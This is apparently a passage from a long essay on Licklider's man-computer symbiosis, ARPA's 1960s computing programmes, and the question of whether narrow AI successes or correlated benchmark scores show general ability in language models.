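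If Kita means that Licklider rejected thinking machines altogether, other evidence counts against that reading. In his 1957 manuscript, Licklider saw little reason to keep either partner to its apparent zone, and in a section on artificial intelligence he recommended exploring the field. He also knew Marvin Minsky, who became one of the field's founders. Minsky had been a student in his Harvard seminar in the late 1940s, and the two had often built electronic devices together for experiments on learning.

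In 1961 Licklider drafted a report called "The Cerebral Frontier" for a panel of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, on behalf of a committee on artificial intelligence, bionics (engineering modelled on living things) and man-computer symbiosis. The three fields were competing for the same money. Licklider presented symbiosis as the most practical, but he admitted that the fields overlapped and recommended that the Air Force fund artificial intelligence as well. One of his reasons was that able "young research workers" were eager to enter the field. Kita thinks he meant Minsky and McCarthy.

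Licklider could have recommended money for his friends' research without expecting it to succeed, and progress in artificial intelligence would have improved the computer's half of the partnership. Still, it would be odd for someone who objected to automation on principle to ask the Air Force to pay for research into machines that think by themselves. Kita's evidence shows that he opposed designing systems around full automation before anyone could build it, which is compatible with his 1960 concession. Neither the talk nor the paper contains any sign that he thought machines would always need people.

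### How the dates turned out

Licklider's forecast for speech recognition looks worst. He expected practically significant speech recognition in "perhaps five years". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reviewed the paper's predictions in *Licklider 1960* (December 2023) and put the wait at 62 years. That count ends with the 2022 release of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer.

Part of the gap comes from using different standards. Karpathy was asking when speech recognition became good enough for casual use, whereas the 2,000-word recognizer Licklider had in mind only had to handle careful dictation. Dictation programs with far larger vocabularies were on sale in the 1990s, so a fairer figure for the delay is about thirty years.

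The reasoning behind the estimate was better than the estimate. Licklider wrote that two or three years earlier, specialists had expected to spend ten or fifteen years building up their knowledge of acoustics, phonetics and psychology. By 1960 many hoped that computers would speed up this work, and quite a few suspected that sophisticated programs could recognize speech well without much of that knowledge. The second group was right, though decades too early. Whisper learned from an enormous collection of recordings and transcripts, and nobody had to write the rules of phonetics into it.

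The Air Force group's date was wrong too. A historian quoted by Muehlhauser wrote that the intelligent machine seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than at the end of the 1960s. Karpathy wrote that the forecast "evokes a snicker today" and was not sure it had come true even by 2023. Licklider did better in expecting linked computer centers by 1970 or 1975, which Karpathy compares to cloud computing. Karpathy also gave him credit for expecting people and computers to work together for a long time, although by 2023 that period had lasted about four times the fifteen years in the paper.

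Karpathy counts the large shared display as a major misprediction, since most people ended up working alone with a keyboard and mouse. This seems a little harsh, because Licklider was listing equipment that a good partnership would need and gave no date for it.

Some of Karpathy's verdicts now look dated. He observed that Licklider had wanted people to be able to give computers goals, but that more than sixty years later programmers were still mostly writing out the steps. Three years after his review, many programmers describe what they want in English and have an AI agent write the steps, usually in the same programming languages as before. Karpathy also thought that computers had begun to make general progress in thinking only in about the last year, so he was judging the end of Licklider's interim from very near the start of that change.

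## What did the idea build in the 1960s?

Licklider had allowed five years to develop man-computer symbiosis, and in October 1962 the Pentagon gave him money to try. He became the first director of what is now known as the Information Processing Techniques Office, part of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which paid outside laboratories to do research for the Defense Department. ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, wanted someone to oversee research on command and control, the systems commanders use to follow events and give orders. Licklider persuaded him that the problems of command and control were really problems of people working with computers. Then, whenever he could, he got officials to call his mission "interactive computing".

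### Ten laboratories

Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he had about $14 million, of which seven or nine million was already committed to the System Development Corporation (SDC), a company that had grown by writing programs for SAGE. He thought the rest would pay for about ten laboratories. Each needed a computer and people to run it, so he thought $300,000 was the least a laboratory could use. He wanted to promise money for three years at a time because he did not expect to stay long. In the preface to Digital Equipment Corporation's *In Memoriam* (1990), Robert Taylor, who later ran the office, wrote that its budget was larger than what all other government agencies combined spent on computer research.

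Eight of the first nine organisations that Licklider funded worked on time-sharing. He chose that focus himself. The 1961 study that guided the Pentagon in setting up his office recommended research on pattern recognition, decision-making and communication between people and machines, but never mentioned time-sharing. Four of the nine were also funded for artificial intelligence: SDC and the groups led by Newell at Carnegie, McCarthy at Stanford and Minsky at MIT. So Licklider was also paying for the research that he expected to end the partnership between people and computers one day.

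SDC owned one of four new SAGE computers that the Air Force had decided not to use, and ran it as a batch processor. Licklider hated this. He gave a contract to a small firm run by Fredkin, his former colleague at BBN, so that Fredkin could take the Cambridge way of working to California. SDC's programmers then turned the computer into a time-sharing system. Licklider later admitted that he was "cheating a little bit", since SDC had every right to its own vision.

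### One machine, thirty users

In *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing* (1983), McCarthy defined time-sharing as a system that lets each user behave as though he alone controlled a computer. A supervisory program does this by running one user's program for a fraction of a second, recording where it stopped, and moving on to the next. If the programs do not all fit in main memory, it copies one out to a magnetic drum or disc and brings another in. It must also stop each program from overwriting the others.

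Time-sharing works because people are slow. Suppose a user thinks for 30 seconds between requests and each request takes half a second of computing. One user then occupies the machine for less than 2 per cent of the time, and thirty users occupy it for about half. But if moving each program in and out of memory takes another half-second, the same thirty users need almost all of the machine's time and start to wait for one another. Licklider warned in 1963 that time-sharing would not be much good without fast transfers. By 1968 large systems could typically serve 20 to 30 people at once.

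Licklider usually defended time-sharing on grounds of cost, as he had in his 1960 list of prerequisites, but a better explanation for his preference is that people who share a computer can also share what is stored in it. A scientist with her own small machine would have had only the programs and data she put there, whereas on a shared machine she could also use a colleague's. Licklider had wanted centers of this kind since 1957. Cost doesn't fully explain his preference, because he acknowledged in a 1962 paper that computing was getting cheaper, that one person thinking with a medium-sized computer was no longer wholly uneconomic, and that cost had mattered less in military systems such as SAGE.

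Wesley Clark, who had designed the TX-2, thought time-sharing was a mistake. In Pelkey's *Interview of Wesley (Wes) Clark* (2010), recorded in 1988, he recalled that Fredkin had proposed turning the TX-2 into a time-sharing machine. Clark refused because he thought it would immediately mean that "you couldn't use the displays interactively". A typewriter needs only a few characters at a time, and its user hardly notices a pause. A picture that follows a light pen needs large bursts of data as soon as the hand moves, and a computer busy with twenty other people cannot supply them. Clark wanted to find out how much one person could do with all of a computer's power, so he had people sign up for the TX-2 by the hour.

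MIT set up a committee on its future computing needs, and Clark concluded that its purpose was to endorse time-sharing. He and the chairman, Herbert Teager, declined to sign the final report. Licklider was delighted with it, and ARPA then funded Project MAC, MIT's large time-sharing program.

Sketchpad, the most impressive interactive program of the period, supports Clark's view. It let a person draw on a screen with a light pen, and Ivan Sutherland wrote it on the TX-2 in the hours when he had the machine to himself. Licklider admired it so much that he chose Sutherland as his successor. Clark designed the LINC, a computer small enough to fit in a laboratory. According to the National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2017), scientists first used it in an experiment in April 1962, to analyse a cat's nerve responses as they happened.

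### Engelbart's lost year

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in Menlo Park, California, had decided in 1951 to spend his career helping people cope with complex and urgent problems. He imagined himself at a large screen, an idea he got from the radar consoles he had once serviced. The Air Force had given him a small grant starting in 1959, but other agencies turned him down. One doubted that he could hire good programmers in the Palo Alto area, so far from the centers of computer expertise.

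In *Workstation History and the Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, Engelbart (1986) remembered "figuratively standing at the door" with a proposal when Licklider arrived at ARPA. He thought Licklider could hardly refuse after advertising man-computer symbiosis, and by early 1963 he had funding. Engelbart had asked for his own computer, but Licklider told him to connect a display to SDC's newly shared machine in Santa Monica, hundreds of miles away. Engelbart's group in Menlo Park ended up with a telephone line to that machine and a small computer to manage the line. The small computer cost more than $100,000 and started up from paper tape.

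Engelbart called that first year "very unproductive". He attributed this to various reasons common in pioneering work, so the distant computer, a part of the plan he had not wanted, may not have been the only cause. Licklider then offered to support something closer to the original proposal, but he could not pay for both a small staff and a computer. Taylor, then at NASA, rescued the project with an offer Engelbart had not expected.

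### A trained person with tools

Engelbart had brought Licklider a report on his conceptual framework. In the published version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their purposes and find solutions. He thought people already did this by four means. Artifacts are the physical tools. Language is the way people divide the world into concepts and the symbols they attach to them. Methodology is the procedures and strategies a person uses to organise work towards a goal. Training is the practice that makes the other three usable. Engelbart therefore wanted to improve "a trained human being together with his artifacts, language, and methodology".

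A writer who moves from a typewriter to a screen shows why Engelbart grouped tools, methods, language and training together. At first she writes as before but corrects faster. Once she finds that paragraphs are easy to move, she adopts a new method, writing fragments in any order and arranging them later. She needs words for the new operations and some weeks of practice before they feel natural, and by then she may want a different editing program. Engelbart expected the largest gains to come from several such rounds of change in both people and their tools.

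Licklider's symbiosis gives the computer a different role from Engelbart's augmentation. Licklider described the person and the computer as dissimilar partners, each with its own share of the work. Engelbart treated the computer as one of the artifacts a person uses to think, with the person remaining the only thinker. Licklider also expected his partnership to be superseded, whereas Engelbart's definition of augmentation includes no end date.

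Licklider and Engelbart also expected different things of users. Licklider had wanted speech recognition partly so that busy people would not have to learn to type. Engelbart's group invented the mouse and a set of keys pressed with one hand, and he expected people to practise using them. Licklider's approach probably made computers easier to introduce, but Engelbart hoped that the extra effort would eventually let people do more.

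### The intergalactic memo

On 23 April 1963, Licklider wrote to the researchers he was funding to postpone a meeting. His *Memorandum For Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network* (Licklider, 1963) also discussed at length what might happen if their computers were connected. According to History of Computer Communications' *Networking*, he later said that the network's name was "intentionally grandiloquent" because making time-sharing work was all they could manage.

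Licklider's example of using the network came from the kind of work he had timed in 1957. A researcher at SDC has results from a listening test and wants to fit curves to them. He has programs for some curves but none for plotting a good graph, so he searches his own computer, then the other centers, and finds a suitable program at Berkeley. It is in FORTRAN and his own programs are in JOVIAL, but the network links them. Nobody has the curve-fitting program he needs next, so he writes it and files it for others. If its name breaks the network's conventions, the system alerts him. Licklider did not want the user to have to decide whether to send the data to the program or the program to the data.

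The scale was modest, with at least four large computers and six or eight small ones. The difficulty was that every center did things its own way. Licklider compared this to the science-fiction problem of how unrelated beings could start a conversation, and suggested that the centers would at least need an agreed way to ask, "What language do you speak?"

Licklider chose not to build the network, because the individual systems were hard enough to run. In November 1964, after leaving ARPA, he argued for it in a conversation with Sutherland and Larry Roberts, a Lincoln Laboratory researcher, on a train to a conference in Virginia. Roberts came away convinced that connecting computers was the problem to work on. Taylor, as the office's third director, started the project that became the Arpanet, an ancestor of the internet, and recruited Roberts to run it.

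Clark, who disliked time-sharing, solved part of the language problem. At a meeting in Michigan he listened to people from the laboratories argue about how each large computer would communicate with all the others. With 14 computers there are 91 possible pairs. He proposed giving every site an identical small computer to handle messages, so that each laboratory only had to connect its large computer to the small one beside it.

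### Libraries and meetings

Licklider's book *Libraries of the Future* (1965) came out of a study funded by the Council on Library Resources, which he had begun at BBN before going to ARPA. His group wanted to store the text and diagrams of whole collections, but its computer had room for only about three short articles. The group did write a program that helped a reader study a document and trace its references. Licklider proposed a "procognitive system", a network meant to help people gain and use knowledge. It would have four levels of linked computers, with consoles at the lowest level where readers could work on documents as well as retrieve them.

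By 1968 Licklider was thinking more about people working together than about one person at a console. He and Taylor opened *The Computer as a Communication Device* by predicting that people would soon communicate better through a machine than face to face. They defined communication as "cooperative modeling". People come to a project meeting with different pictures of the project in their heads, which the others cannot inspect. A sketch or outline gives them something to point at and correct, and a computer could supply one that also showed the effects of a change. Licklider and Taylor suspected that telephone calls were worse than meetings because callers had no such shared model, not because they could not see each other's faces.

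Licklider and Taylor's evidence was a meeting that Engelbart had run. The participants sat around six screens, and anyone could move a pointer on them with a mouse. Each speaker's outline appeared as he talked, with the files behind it ready to open. They thought the group did a week's work in two days. But both men had funded Engelbart, and nobody held a comparison meeting without the computer. Everyone was also in the same room, so nobody could tell from the meeting whether seeing faces mattered.

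They also calculated that a console, a share of a computer, storage, a leased line and programs cost just under $11 per person per hour, or $16 if the console and personal files stood idle three-quarters of the time. Including the traveller's time, a day trip from Boston to Washington cost about the same per hour of meeting. The price of computing was halving at least every two years.

That trend weakened the economic case for time-sharing. At that rate, a machine like Engelbart's $100,000 computer of 1963 would have cost about $6,000 by 1971 and $1,600 by 1975, so buying one for each person would eventually make sense. In *Working Together*, Engelbart and Lehtman describe the personal computer as partly a reaction to "overloaded and frustrating timesharing systems", and add that it set back the tools for groups that people had built on those systems. Clark was right that people would want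 their own computers, but they did lose something by not sharing one, as Licklider thought they would.

The 1968 paper also describes the OLIVER, a program that would act for its owner on the network, handling minor matters and learning whom he respected and who could see his files. It is an early sketch of an AI assistant, but Licklider and Taylor did not discuss whether such a program is a tool or a teammate, which is still disputed. They did ask whether being online would be "a privilege or a right", and warned that a network open only to a favoured few could widen differences in intellectual opportunity.

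### What Licklider can take credit for

Licklider said there was "nothing I can point to with pride" as his own work from his two years at ARPA. He told Aspray and Norberg that he had to buy into projects already under way, because he needed something to demonstrate before he left. The Office of Naval Research was already paying for MIT's time-sharing system when ARPA added its money, and the Air Force had backed Engelbart before ARPA did. McCarthy remembered thinking about time-sharing around 1955, before Licklider wrote about it.

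Licklider claimed to be good at choosing people and thought that picking Sutherland may have been the best thing he did. Taylor credited him with much more. He wrote that no American university granted a doctorate in computer science before Licklider's time at ARPA, and that ARPA's money supported the research behind four of the first programs, at Berkeley, Carnegie, MIT and Stanford. Taylor was a friend writing a memorial and had run the same office, but on this point his account seems fairer than Licklider's. Most of the projects had begun without Licklider, but they might have stayed small and separate without his funding and his habit of bringing the researchers together.

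The case for crediting the office with symbiosis itself is weaker. By 1968 the leading shared systems served about a thousand people, who could get answers quickly enough to keep their train of thought. But Licklider and Taylor wrote that most computers still did "informational housekeeping", such as payrolls and bank balances, and that people had seldom used them to make sense of situations they did not yet understand.

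## Why does success at one hard task not show general ability?

The length of Licklider's interim depended partly on how much the programs of the 1950s had already achieved. Gelernter's geometry program did something most people find hard, and many researchers, though not Licklider, expected programs to do the rest of human thinking soon. Their inference was understandable, because a person who can prove geometry theorems can usually handle other kinds of thinking too.

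### From one test score to another

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and psychologists have found the same thing many times since. They measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, and say that a single general factor, usually called *g*, accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences in people's scores.

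Suppose that skill at chess and scores on a verbal test have a correlation of 0.6, which is a little higher than usual. A woman who is two standard deviations above average at chess plays better than about 98 people in 100. The best guess at her verbal score is the correlation multiplied by her chess score,

0.6 × 2 = 1.2

standard deviations above average, which would put her ahead of about 88 people in 100. The guess could easily be wrong, since people with her chess score differ in verbal ability by about 0.8 of a standard deviation. But the chance that she is above average on the verbal test is about 93 per cent, so her chess is good evidence.

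Now suppose a chess engine plays exactly as well as she does. The same calculation gives 1.2, but the answer is worthless, because the 0.6 came from measuring people and need not apply to a machine.

Psychologists disagree about why human abilities correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates *g* as a statistical regularity from *g* as a single mental capacity that causes the regularity. Some psychologists believe such a capacity exists. Others think that each test uses many small mental processes, some of which other tests also use, or that abilities strengthen one another as a child grows up. All these explanations refer to something in people's brains or upbringing. The woman became good at chess with memory and concentration that she also uses for reading, whereas the engine has only what its engineers needed for chess.

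### The hope for chess

In a 1958 paper on chess programs, which Licklider cited two years later, Newell, Shaw and Simon suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Muehlhauser quotes a later account by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who say early AI researchers believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. The researchers thought they could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work. On this view, a chess program did not have to be good at anything else, as long as its builders learned how thinking works. Feigenbaum and McCorduck say somebody should have noticed that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional.

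Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program was not yet close to success. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus traced its reputation through the literature in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation. In 1958 the three wrote that they had not fully debugged the program but that it was good in the opening. The next year Norbert Wiener told a philosophy conference that chess machines would answer a master's moves with the textbook replies until some point in the middle game. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the program in 35 moves.

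Chess programs later improved largely by examining more moves. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead for each side means considering 35⁸ sequences, or about 2.25 trillion. Alpha-beta pruning, which several researchers including Newell and Simon invented independently, removes most of this work. Once a program has found a safe move, it can reject another move as soon as it finds that it loses its queen to one reply, without examining the other replies. If it tries the best moves first, it has to check only about 3 million sequences.

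Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, used chips designed for chess to examine around 200 million positions a second. At that speed, 2.25 trillion positions would take about three hours, and 3 million less than a fiftieth of a second. Its engineers also gave it a great deal of chess knowledge, but they did not need a theory of human thinking.

The hope of 1958 assumed there was no other way to play great chess. In a passage reprinted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, John McCarthy wrote that chess programs capture some human chess abilities but rely on the limited branching of the move tree. He meant that only a few continuations in each position need a serious look. Unlike a chess player, someone trying to settle a quarrel between two friends has no list of 35 legal moves to choose from and no rule that defines success.

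### The first-step fallacy

By 1965 Dreyfus thought he saw the same pattern across the whole field, in which early success was followed by optimism and then a stall. Machine translation was his clearest case. Engineers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five American government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research over the next ten years but achieved little. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had quickly solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. Gelernter, encouraged by his geometry program, predicted in 1960 that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they did not.

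Dreyfus used Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that researchers have been moving along a single line towards AI ever since their first program, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Each branch does bring the monkey closer, but it will eventually reach the top of the tree, and nothing it learns about climbing will help it build a rocket.

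Dreyfus also claimed to know where progress would stop, and he thought that point was near. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and thought digital computers would do well in only two of them. He put chess in one of the others, because the number of possible moves grows so fast that a difference in degree becomes a difference in kind. He was wrong about chess, since Deep Blue was a digital computer and played it well. He had taken the failures of 1965 as evidence of a permanent limit. This is the first-step fallacy in reverse, because a stalled program doesn't show that the next method will stall too.

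Dreyfus's critics pointed to his overconfidence. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, singled out Dreyfus's suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Muehlhauser, looking back, still calls Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of the early years. It seems that Dreyfus's objection to the optimists' reasoning was sound, but his own forecasts were not much better than theirs.

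Dreyfus's practical advice was close to Licklider's. He wanted researchers to work on cooperation between people and digital computers in the short run, and noted that Bar-Hillel and others had proposed a "symbiosis" between the two. He imagined a chess player who picks an interesting line of play and has a machine count out the alternatives. But Licklider expected machines that think alone to replace the partnership one day, while Dreyfus believed that such machines would have to be entirely different from digital computers.

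### Is there a line from narrow to general?

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes four fallacies that she thinks lead AI researchers to overconfident predictions. One is the first-step fallacy, the assumption that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. People who see a machine do something amazing in one area often conclude that the whole field has moved that much closer to general AI. Commentators hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM said much the same of Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and others said it of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

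Her second fallacy helps to explain the first. People judge how advanced a machine is by how hard its task would be for them, but that is a poor guide to how hard the task is for a machine. Researchers at Google DeepMind described Go as one of the most challenging domains. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades, which children play at parties, was much harder for the AI systems of the time. Mitchell follows the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued that perception and movement have been evolving for a billion years, and abstract reasoning for very little of that time. People therefore see and walk without noticing how much skill it takes, and they are impressed by chess because they are bad at it.

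Of Mitchell's examples, Deep Blue never became the basis of a general AI system, and today's language models do not descend from Watson. GPT-3, however, probably was a step towards more general systems, because OpenAI and its competitors improved on the same basic design and got systems that handle far more kinds of work. This does not refute Mitchell, whose point is that success in one area is not enough to show that it is such a step. But the fallacy she describes cannot be used to dismiss a particular advance. Judging an advance requires looking at what it consists of, and especially at whether the same method also works on other tasks.

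### Skill and the cost of learning it

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in 2019 that researchers had been measuring skill instead of intelligence. As Krakauer summarises the argument, a developer can give a system skill by supplying enough training data. Chollet proposed defining a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Measuring this requires accounting for what its makers built in (its priors), the practice or data it has had (its experience), and how far the new tasks differ from the ones it practised on.

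Suppose two programs each win 60 per cent of their rummy games against the same club players. The first needed ten million practice games to reach that level, and the second needed 20. The club then changes a rule so that aces count low instead of high. To get back to 60 per cent, the first program needs another million games, and the second needs 3. Although their scores were identical before the change, the second program is far more intelligent on Chollet's definition, because it acquired the same skill with a tiny fraction of the practice. But if a programmer had written a complete rummy strategy for each rule into the second program, it would deserve little of that credit, because the programmer had done the learning.

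By this standard, Deep Blue had hardly any intelligence at all. It learned very little, and its engineers supplied the chess.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. This suits the question of general cognitive competence, which includes handling unfamiliar tasks, because nobody can practise a new task ten million times in advance. The definition is harder to apply to a system that has read much of the internet. Such a system may pick up a new card game from two examples, which looks very efficient, but it has also read thousands of descriptions of other card games, and a tester has to decide how much of that reading counts as practice. A similar problem arises with people, because no experimenter can measure everything that evolution and childhood have given them. The definition also doesn't measure usefulness, since someone who only wants a strong rummy opponent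 under the old rules has no reason to care how much practice the program needed.

### One kind of training, many tasks

Chess engines are easy to criticize because each does only one thing. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the label "AI" hides this specialization. Programs that play chess, predict protein shapes and translate languages are separate systems built for separate purposes, she writes, and grouping them under one name creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly.

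Her argument works well for chess and proteins but less well for translation. A developer trains a modern language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and then trains it further on examples and feedback. The same model can then translate, write programs, answer questions about medical genetics and solve algebra problems. Deep Blue's success at chess gave no reason to expect it to do anything else, but a language model's success at one task may be a reason to expect success at others. Researchers have tried to measure this by testing models the way psychologists test people.

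Ilić and Gignac collected the results of 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and reading. In one test question, the model reads about a woman trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away, then picks the most likely next event. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A single general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the differences between models, well above the figure for people.

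So the calculation that failed for the chess engine can be made for a language model. A model two standard deviations above the average model on one of these tests should be about 1.5 above it on another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found a typical correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on the tests it follows. The correlation was nearly as strong between tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, as between tests of the same kind.

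It is reasonable to expect a language model that does unusually well at mathematics to be better than most models at law, so its success at mathematics is much better evidence of breadth than anything Newell and Simon had.

### What the correlation can show

The correlation describes how models compare with one another, so it does not measure how good they are. If all 591 models had scored ten points lower on every test, the correlations would be the same. Ilić and Gignac point out that a general factor appears in people at every level of ability, so finding one in machines is not a sign that they have reached a human level. The method also cannot detect a gap that all models share. When every model fails a test, or every model passes it, their scores do not vary and there is nothing to correlate.

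The 12 tests also covered a narrow range. None measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and the three knowledge tests were nearly the same test, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with one another. For such reasons Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten popular tests, and describes this as partly a sign that many tests measure the same thing. According to *ADELE technical blog*, different studies have found one, two or three factors, mainly because they used different models and too narrow a range of tests.

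A more serious problem is that scores can rise together for reasons unrelated to a shared ability. If a school added an hour of French and an hour of swimming to the timetable every year, then across ten years of leavers, good swimmers would tend to speak good French, although neither skill helps the other. Language models pose a similar problem, because developers have made each generation better than the last at nearly everything.

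Krakauer analysed 19 models with complete scores on five tests and found that one factor explained 90 per cent of the variance. When he removed the part of each score that the model's release date could predict, the figure fell to 77 per cent, so the passage of time accounts for only part of the general factor. He also compared models released close together. The factor explained 92 per cent of the variance among seven models from 2023 and early 2024, and 77 per cent among seven from the middle of 2024. He attributes the drop to laboratories beginning to specialise.

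Krakauer calls his results, which cover only seven models, provisional. He also concludes that models gain one ability partly at the expense of another, because the scores left after subtracting the general factor mostly had negative correlations, averaging −0.24. That average does not show a trade-off. When five tests contribute almost equally to the general factor, each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, so a model that is above its expected level on some tests must be below it on others. This constraint produces an average correlation of about −0.25 whether or not the model has given anything up. The pattern of which tests stay together may still mean something.

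### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs a model's performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability is separate and needs its own work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do everything. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, fit the contingent world because it was useless for anything else. Early language models looked more like the deep world, because training on ordinary web text made them better than specialised programs at many language tasks.

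Removing the effect of release dates doesn't settle whether models have a general ability. Among models released in the same month, the one from the richest laboratory may be best at everything simply because its developer could pay for work on every skill. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, tended to score higher on the general factor, with a correlation of 0.54. That could be because size improves a general ability, or because richer developers build larger models and also pay for work on each skill separately.

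Epoch AI found a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. In its wider collection of tests, the main factor explained only about half the variance. A second, much weaker factor distinguished models that were good at carrying out long tasks with tools but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on this factor were nearly all Claude models from Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding agents, so the author called it "Claudiness". This pattern would not have appeared if improving at coding had improved everything equally. But the factor was only borderline statistically significant, and the author does not put much weight on it.

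The difference matters most for tasks that no developer has prepared for. In the deep world, a better model would probably be better at those too. In the contingent world, it would improve only where somebody had paid for the improvement, and models would keep improving only while the funding lasted. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that could not have been in their training and seeing whether the results follow the general factor. It admits that this is difficult because outsiders do not know what the training contained.

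*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that recent audits of testing methods seriously undermine the case for general ability based on rising benchmark scores. It also makes the much stronger claim that artificial general intelligence is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems such an intelligence would have to reproduce. The audits, even if right, don't support this second claim, because poor tests would make it less certain how general today's systems are without showing that no system could ever be general.

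### Can one odd failure disprove general ability?

Language models also make mistakes that seem absurd in something that can solve hard problems. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, trace some of these to how a model takes in text. A program first cuts the text into fragments, and it may split "therapist" into "the" and "rapist", or separate a negative prefix from its word so that the model gets the meaning backwards. They argue that people and models can give similar answers by very different processes, and so fail in different places.

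When a person fails at something very easy, it is usually right to doubt that she can do harder things of the same kind. A man who cannot add 7 and 5 is unlikely to be good at algebra, because people learn algebra by building on arithmetic. Like the inference from chess, this inference depends on facts about people. A language model acquires its abilities in a different order, so its failure to count the letters in a word is poor evidence about its algebra. The reason for not inferring general ability from Deep Blue's chess is also a reason for not inferring a lack of general ability from a miscounted word.

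The failure shows that the model is unreliable at counting letters, which is enough to rule it out for some purposes. But generally competent people also misjudge the lengths of lines in optical illusions and forget a telephone number within a minute. A single failure can only disprove the claim that a system never fails. Repeated failures across many unrelated tasks, particularly unfamiliar ones, would be strong evidence against general ability.

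How capable a model seems depends largely on who chooses the examples. Suppose a model could do 95 per cent of the mental tasks that people do, and a thousand users each tried it on one task picked at random. About fifty would see it fail, and people would share the strangest of those failures. Developers also choose examples. Google, for instance, released Gemini 3 with a table of nineteen tests on which it was the best model available.

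After Watson's victory in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman suggested a way round this. According to Ilić and Gignac, he thought Watson would probably do badly on reasoning tasks, since IBM had designed it to answer *Jeopardy!* questions. He proposed that experts on human intelligence write a new set of tests for machines. At the first level, the builders could add data and programs to suit the tests, as IBM had done for the quiz. At the second, the machine could use only the data and programs it already had, and Detterman would call only a machine that passed this level truly intelligent. On such tests, a machine that gave one absurd answer would lose only that question, as a person would.

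## How much of human cognition do AI systems now cover?

Detterman wanted experts on human intelligence to write tests for machines. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. Most of its 33 authors are AI researchers, but one is Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who works on the theory behind most modern intelligence tests. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it turns that definition into a score out of 100.

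### Ten abilities, ten points each

The score uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which researchers built by giving people many mental tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing, and divides those into narrow ones, such as identifying the rule behind a pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each ten points.

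They described the tasks and gave examples instead of writing a fixed exam, and left testers to use the best tests available, partly because automatic tests tend to cover an ability badly. To test memory, a tester might ask a model to summarise the end of a novel she showed it the day before. To test adaptation, which is part of reasoning, she might use a card-sorting game in which the player has to work out the rule after being told only whether each choice was right.

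| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned 36 of the 40 points for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but only 21 of the 60 for everything else. Researchers call a pattern of abilities far above human level in some areas and below it in others a jagged profile. The score doesn't show how far a model exceeds human level, because a model that does mathematics far better than a well-educated adult gets the same ten points as one that only matches that adult.

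Hendrycks and colleagues split speed into ten one-point tests. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each scored three points, for reading, writing and doing simple arithmetic quickly. Neither scored for reacting the moment a signal appears, picking the angriest of several voices or drawing circles with a mouse. GPT-5 handled pictures and sound slowly, and GPT-4 could not handle them at all.

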